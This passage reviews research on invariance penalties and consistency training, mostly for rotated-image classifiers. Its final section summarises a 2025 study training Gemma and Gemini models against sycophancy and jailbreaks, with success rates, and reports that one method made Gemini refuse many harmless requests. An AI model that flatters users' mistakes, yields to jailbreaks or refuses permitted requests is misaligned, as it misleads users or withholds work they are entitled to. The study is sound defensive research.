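Wang and colleagues recommend the squared ℓ₂ distance and rank ℓ₁ second. Their results are weak evidence for preferring one to the other, because the robust accuracies of the two never differ by more than 0.6 points. A better argument, which they make in their preprint, is that the ℓ₁ distance is harder to optimise because it isn't differentiable everywhere. As the difference between two logits shrinks from 3 to 0.01, the slope of the squared penalty falls from 6 to 0.02, while the slope of the ℓ₁ penalty stays at 1. The squared penalty therefore corrects large differences first and weakens as the logits converge, while the ℓ₁ penalty stays equally strong until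 they are equal and can then overshoot.

Wang and colleagues also recommend penalising logits instead of softmax outputs, to strengthen the penalty's influence during training. The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. A penalty on the probabilities would therefore have little effect on a confident network, even if its logits differed a lot between copies. They report substantially worse results from penalising either the softmax output or the layer before the logits, but don't give the numbers.

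### Which copy

The simplest way to choose a transformed copy for training is at random, but the network will often already handle that copy well. Wang and colleagues instead test a fixed extreme, such as the 60° rotation, and the worst case, which is the copy with the highest classification loss. Finding the worst case means trying every transformation in A at each training step, so five rotations require five predictions per image. They recommend training on the worst case, which is also what robust accuracy measures.

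They tested both versions, with the squared ℓ₂ penalty on logits, on ResNet-34 and three architectures designed to handle rotation. The figures are accuracies averaged over nine angles within 60° of upright.

| Architecture | Base version | Penalty, fixed extreme | Penalty, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.4% | 66.5% | 71.1% |
| Group convolution | 38.5% | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| Spatial transformer | 45.9% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
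| Equivariant transformer | 56.9% | 65.1% | 57.7% |

An ordinary network trained with the penalty beat the base version of every specialised network. Over all 24 angles tested, ResNet-34 improved from 31.2% to 52.8%. Training used only clockwise rotations of up to 60°, so the gain extends to some angles outside the training range. Using the worst case usually worked better, but not for the equivariant transformer.

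These are average accuracies, so robust accuracy may be lower. The comparison also lacks a network trained on rotated copies without the penalty, so it does not show how much of ResNet-34's 26-point gain came from the penalty.

Another of their experiments does separate the two effects. They trained networks on ImageNet photographs with changes in contrast and tested them on sketches. Plain augmentation raised accuracy from 12.0% to 13.6%, and adding the penalty raised it to 14.1%. Worst-case augmentation reached 14.3% without the penalty and 14.9% with it. The penalty therefore added only about half a percentage point in each case.

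### The effect of the penalty on robust accuracy

Yang and colleagues made a fuller comparison in 2019. They trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and measured robust accuracy with a 775-point grid search like that of Engstrom and colleagues. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
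|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random copies | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random copies, KL penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Worst of ten copies | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst of ten, KL penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| Worst of ten, squared ℓ₂ penalty | 90.5% | 77.1% | 96.5% | 92.6% |

On CIFAR-10, adding the KL penalty to training on random copies raised robust accuracy by 15 points. This worked slightly better than training on the worst of ten copies without a penalty, which takes much more computation. Combining the worst-of-ten search with the penalty worked best. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's weight by robust accuracy on the test images, which slightly favours the penalised networks, but they also report gains over a wide range of weights.

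Unlike Wang and colleagues, they found that KL generally did better than squared ℓ₂. They suggest this is because the KL divergence is an upper bound on the squared ℓ₂ distance between two probability distributions, which makes it the stricter penalty. But they applied their ℓ₂ penalty to logits, where the bound doesn't hold. For example, the logits 6, 1, 2 and 9, 4, 5 have a KL divergence of 0 but a squared ℓ₂ distance of 27. The two penalties differ by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 with the worst-of-ten search, so which one is used probably matters less than whether one is used at all.

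Yang and colleagues also compared these networks with architectures that have built-in symmetries. A group-convolution network trained on randomly rotated images reached a robust accuracy of 71.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the ordinary network trained with random copies and the KL penalty. Its built-in symmetry covers quarter turns, but the test used rotations of at most 30°, so the result is weak evidence about architectures designed for small angles.

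### Why a robust loss favours invariance

Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, every model that minimises the worst-case loss is invariant. This is consistent with the examples of robust networks that aren't invariant, because the theorem concerns a loss such as cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the correct class's predicted probability), whereas robust accuracy depends only on whether the predicted labels are correct.

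The cross-entropy loss favours invariance. For each class, the worst-case loss depends only on the lowest probability the model gives that class across all copies of the image. If two copies have different probabilities, these lowest values add up to less than 1. Scaling them to add up to 1 and using the resulting distribution for every copy would reduce the loss, so at the minimum all copies must have the same probabilities.

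The argument applies to probabilities. Yang and colleagues state the result for logits, but logits can differ between copies by a constant even when the probabilities match. The argument also doesn't cover hidden layers or real networks, which don't reach the minimum.

Their second theorem concerns clean accuracy. If an image's label doesn't depend on which of its transformed versions we see, a model that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss. In principle, robustness then doesn't reduce clean accuracy. If the data also naturally contain all the transformed versions, minimising the ordinary loss requires invariance too.

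SVHN fits these conditions fairly well because people photograph house numbers at various slants. On that dataset, every penalised network in the table had higher clean accuracy than the standard one. On CIFAR-10, the penalised networks lost about two points. This loss shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee the penalty will preserve clean accuracy in practice, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes unlimited data.

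### Theorem 5.1

Wang and colleagues offer a bound on robust error as theoretical support for their method. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_A ≤ r̂ + Σ_i ‖f(x_i) − f(x_i′)‖₁ + φ.

Here r̂ is the error on the unchanged training images, f gives the softmax probabilities, and x_i′ is the copy of image i for which f gives the correct class the lowest probability. The term φ accounts for the difference between the training images and new ones. The bound suggests that a network is robust if it classifies the training images well and its outputs change little under the transformations.

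The theorem depends on several assumptions, including one that Wang and colleagues call A6. Let p(x) be the probability of the correct class for the image x. A6 has two parts:

- If a transformation changes the predicted label, the lowest value of p over A must be smaller than p(x) by a factor of at least e, or about 2.7.
- p(a(x)) must be at least 1 for every transformation a in A.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the second part requires the network to give the correct class a probability of exactly 1 for every copy of every image. Softmax never does this when the logits are finite, except through rounding. A network that did satisfy the condition would make no errors on the training images or their copies, and its outputs wouldn't change between copies of an image. The first two terms of the bound would then be zero, leaving R_A ≤ φ.

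This might look like a slip in the notation, but the proof needs the condition. It has four main steps:

1. Write the increase in training error under the worst transformations as a fall in the share of correct labels.
2. Replace that fall with the average fall in log p, using the first part of A6.
3. Replace the fall in log p with a Wasserstein distance between the outputs.
4. Replace the Wasserstein distance with the sum of ℓ₁ distances, using Proposition A.2.

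The third step requires the logarithm's slope, 1/p, to be at most 1, so p must be at least 1. Wang and colleagues cite the second part of A6 here, and the step fails without it. For example, when p falls by 0.05, from 0.10 to 0.05, log p falls by 0.69.

The theorem would still have problems if f stood for the logits, which Wang and colleagues actually penalise. A correct class's logit can easily be at least 1, but the first part of A6 would then require that logit to fall by a factor of 2.7 whenever a label changes. Adding 100 to every logit would satisfy the second part without changing any prediction, but it would make the first part almost impossible to satisfy. The proof would also no longer apply to cross-entropy, which uses the logarithm of a probability.

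We also cannot drop A6. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5001 for each of 1,000 upright training images and 0.4999 after rotation. Its clean error is zero, and the ℓ₁ distances sum to 0.4. But the network mislabels every rotated image, so its robust error on the training images is 1.

The earlier argument about margins gives a similar bound that does hold. Suppose that, for every training image the network labels correctly, the correct class's probability exceeds the next highest by at least m. Let D be the average, over images, of the output's largest ℓ₁ movement from the original under A. At most a share D/m of the images can move by m or more, as a change of label requires, so

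robust training error ≤ clean training error + D/m.

If m is 0.5 and D is 0.02, the transformations add at most four percentage points of error.

Extending this to new images requires φ, which can be very large. One version of φ in the paper is √((log |Θ| + log(1/δ)) / 2n), where |Θ| is the number of models that training could produce and n is the number of training images. For a network with 60,000 parameters of 32 bits each and 60,000 training images, φ is about 3.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this version gives no useful guarantee even for a network with perfectly invariant outputs.

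Theorem 5.1 therefore provides no guarantee for the networks that Wang and colleagues trained. The corrected argument supports the general idea of reducing movement relative to the margin, but it gives no reason to prefer squared ℓ₂ to other distances, so the case for that penalty has to be based on the experiments.

### When invariance costs accuracy

The penalty's weight, λ, doesn't have to be very large for a collapsed network to have the lower total loss. Suppose a ten-class network has a classification loss of 0.05 and a penalty of 3 before weighting. A collapsed network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a classification loss of 2.30 and no penalty, so its total loss is lower once λ exceeds 0.75.

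A network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking its logits. Dividing the logits of both 4s by 10 reduces their squared ℓ₂ distance from 9 to 0.09 without changing either predicted label. The cross-entropy loss for the upright 4 rises from 0.02 to 0.82 because the network is less confident. With λ = 0.1, the sum of that loss and the weighted penalty still falls from 0.92 to 0.83, even though rotation changes the logits by the same proportion as before.

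*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* provides the clearest measurement of a drawback of training for invariance. It compared small MNIST networks trained with a squared ℓ₂ penalty on logits with networks trained by augmentation alone.

| | Rotation, augmentation | Rotation, penalty | Shifts, augmentation | Shifts, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 87.9% | 96.2% | 93.1% |
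| Logit error | 98.6 | 0.02 | 50.8 | 0.01 |
| Saliency similarity | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The penalty kept the logits nearly constant but doubled the error rate under rotation. Unlike the invariance from augmentation, the invariance from the penalty largely persisted when the digits were blended with pictures of clothing.

Invariance alone can't explain the lost accuracy, because the network with built-in rotation invariance was exactly invariant and still 94.6% accurate. The paper increased the penalty's weight until saliency similarity reached at least 0.95, so the table shows the accuracy lost at near-complete invariance. A smaller weight might have reduced accuracy less.

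We also don't know that the penalty reduced robust accuracy. A logit error of 0.02 means the logits typically move by about 0.2, so the penalised network's robust accuracy is probably close to its average accuracy of 87.9%. That is within the augmented network's possible range of 76% to 94%.

### Reduced sensitivity to every change

The paper's explanation for the lost accuracy is that the penalised network becomes less sensitive to all changes in its input, not only to rotations. It calls this spectral decay and illustrates it with a linear network h(x) = Wx. Let ε be the difference between an image and its rotated copy. The logit error for this pair is ½‖Wε‖², and gradient descent on it with very small steps gives

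W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt).

Over time, the network's response to a change in the direction ε decays to zero, while its response to changes at right angles to ε stays the same. The largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W can stretch any input change, therefore can't increase.

This result is weaker than the explanation it is meant to support. For a single image, the penalty removes sensitivity in only one direction. With many images, the differences cover many directions, some of which may also matter for telling digits apart. But the proof leaves out the classification loss, which can restore sensitivity in those directions.

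The paper therefore also measured sensitivity in its trained networks, using the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. This value was considerably smaller in penalised networks than in augmented ones, for both rotations and shifts. This held for a KL penalty, a squared ℓ₂ penalty, and a squared ℓ₂ penalty divided by the squared length of the logits, though all three penalties also reduced accuracy.

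These measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it. Dividing all the logits by 10 also divides the Jacobian by 10 without changing any label, so some of the reduction may only reflect smaller logits. The normalised penalty still allows a shortcut. Adding 100 to every logit makes the logit vector much longer, which makes the penalty much smaller but leaves the copies as far apart as before.

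If the explanation is right, the penalty can cause excessive invariance, where the representation stays nearly the same under changes that should alter the label. For example, closing the open top of a handwritten 4 can turn it into a 9 while changing only a few pixels, far fewer than rotating the 4 by 60° does. A network that achieves rotation invariance by responding weakly to everything may give the 4 and the 9 almost the same representation, which would make them hard for a later head to separate.

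An invariance penalty can make a network less sensitive to small differences that change an image's label. Neither an invariance score nor robust accuracy identifies this problem, because the invariance score can improve as the network becomes less sensitive, and robust accuracy combines the resulting mistakes with all the others. A tester could collect pairs of images that differ slightly but have different labels, and check that their representations stay apart while the penalty draws rotated copies of the same image together.

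### Penalties that cost no accuracy

Other experiments have increased invariance without reducing accuracy. Hernández-García and colleagues put several copies of each image in every training batch and penalised the ratio of the distance between copies of the same image to the distance between images in general. They had also tracked this ratio during ordinary training. Shrinking all activations equally doesn't lower it, so the copies have to move closer together relative to the rest of the batch. A network can still lower the ratio by collapsing each class to a point, provided the classes stay apart.

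They applied the penalty at every layer, with ten times as much weight on the last layer as on the first. The features became more invariant with depth, except at the final layer. Accuracy was 92.2% with the penalty and 91.5% without it, and training took about 10% longer with it. The 0.7-point difference on 10,000 test images is too small to establish an improvement, but there is no sign that the penalty reduced accuracy. They didn't measure robust accuracy.

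Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, found that accuracy improved when they penalised the KL divergence between the predictions for every pair of copies of an image. They made the copies using random crops and mirror images, with some further changes for one network.

| Dataset and network | One copy per image | Several copies | Several copies, KL penalty |
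|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 74.1% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet, NF-ResNet-101 | 78.2% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet, NFNet-F0 | 80.3% | 81.3% | 81.9% |

They trained each ImageNet network only once, but the three gains are similar. These accuracies are for ordinary test images, not for images under the worst transformation.

A second comparison isolates the effect of agreement between copies. Botev and colleagues averaged the logits of all the copies and calculated one loss from the average, instead of a loss for each copy. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 64.3%. This loss doesn't penalise disagreement, because logits of 10 and −4 from two copies have the same average as two logits of 3. Adding the KL penalty raised accuracy to 75.9%, matching the best result in the table.

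Several differences could explain why a penalty helped here but hurt the small MNIST networks. Crops and mirror images are mild changes that often occur in ordinary photographs, whereas the MNIST networks had to become almost completely invariant to quarter turns. The architectures also differ. No experiment here varied these factors one at a time, so the results probably show only that any harm from the penalty depends on how much invariance it requires and how well the network can achieve it.

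### Pulling only one copy

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, suggest that part of the loss in accuracy occurs because the penalty also changes the original image's representation. They studied adversarial training, where the altered copies contain tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors. An ordinary penalty moves the representations of the original and the altered copy towards each other, and moving the original's can damage a representation that was already good.

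Their remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the original's representation as a fixed target. For the 4, training would pull the tilted digit's representation towards the upright digit's, but not the reverse.

They argue that the ordinary penalty creates a gradient conflict, where a training step that reduces the penalty increases the classification loss. They found conflict in more than 40% of the network's parameters, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two unrelated gradients would conflict in about half of them. Better evidence is that the conflict became strong when the penalty moved only the original's representation, and eased when it moved only the altered copy's.

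Removing the conflict didn't always improve the results. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on individual pixels. Gradient similarity is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
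| Ordinary penalty | 82.9% | 46.5% | 0.06 |
| With stop-gradient | 82.5% | 45.2% | 0.68 |
| With separate batch normalisation | 84.4% | 48.0% | 0.14 |
| With both | 85.5% | 49.3% | 0.59 |

Batch normalisation rescales activations using their average and spread over a training batch. If a batch mixes original and altered images, these statistics suit neither kind, so Waseda and colleagues normalised the two kinds separately during training. The stop-gradient helped only when combined with this change. On CIFAR-100, the combination raised the same architecture's clean accuracy from 60.2% to 67.0% and its robust accuracy from 19.7% to 22.3%.

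Gradient conflict is therefore at most part of the explanation. Rotations alter images differently, and these experiments don't show whether a stop-gradient would help with rotated images.

### Consistency training for language models

The same choice between matching outputs and matching representations arises for language models. Here, the original is a plain question or request, and the transformed copy adds text that shouldn't affect the answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) studies two failures in which the added text does change the answer. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse.

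Two methods train a model to treat an altered prompt like the plain one. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) first records the model's own answer to the plain prompt, then trains it to give that answer to the altered prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared ℓ₂ distance between the model's internal activations on the altered prompt and the original model's activations on the plain prompt, which stay fixed during training.

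ACT can compare activations only where the two prompts have matching text, so Irpan and colleagues used the text that both prompts share at the end. They had found that training on all positions led to divergent behaviour. They averaged the penalty over all layers and gave it a weight of only 0.0001, because even small gradients from activations could greatly change the model's behaviour.

Before training any model this way, they tested the idea on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, by copying in activations from the plain prompt while it processed the altered one. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying at a single layer gave only 65%, so the added text was influencing the answer through more than one layer.

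The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and how often jailbreaks succeeded on the ClearHarm test set.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided: before | BCT | ACT | Jailbreaks succeeding: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
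| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

BCT and ACT were about equally good at reducing sycophancy in the Gemma models, but BCT was much better at stopping jailbreaks. Because ACT constrains the model's internal computation more directly, Irpan and colleagues had expected it either to be too hard to train or to work much better, but neither happened. Using both methods together on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same results as BCT alone, perhaps because the BCT gradients were much larger.

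In the sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the model's answers more consistent but increased the distance between activations. ACT reduced that distance but barely reduced the BCT loss. Yet the two trained models avoided sycophancy at almost the same rate, 74.0% and 73.3%. They therefore behaved similarly despite opposite changes in activation distance, much as some image classifiers have similar robust accuracy but different invariance scores.

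The rise under BCT does not prove that the two prompts' representations moved apart. The plotted distance appears to be the ACT loss, which compares the trained model's activations on the altered prompt with the original model's activations on the plain one. If BCT moved the activations for both prompts in the same direction, that distance would rise even though the two stayed equally close to each other. The distance is also not normalised, so larger activations could increase it.

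Consistency training lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions without a suggested answer, from 90.3% to 87.8% with ACT and to 89.1% with BCT. Both methods slightly raised accuracy for the larger Gemma models.

The jailbreak experiments had a larger side effect. On 105 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, the share that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% after BCT, but only to 95.2% after ACT. BCT apparently taught the model to refuse many prompts that looked like jailbreaks, even harmless ones. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce this problem. They also warn that models may learn to ignore too much of a prompt, and that their tests might not detect every loss of attention to detail.

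BCT trains a model to match its own answers to plain prompts, so if the model handles a plain prompt badly, it learns to handle the altered prompt badly too. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one.
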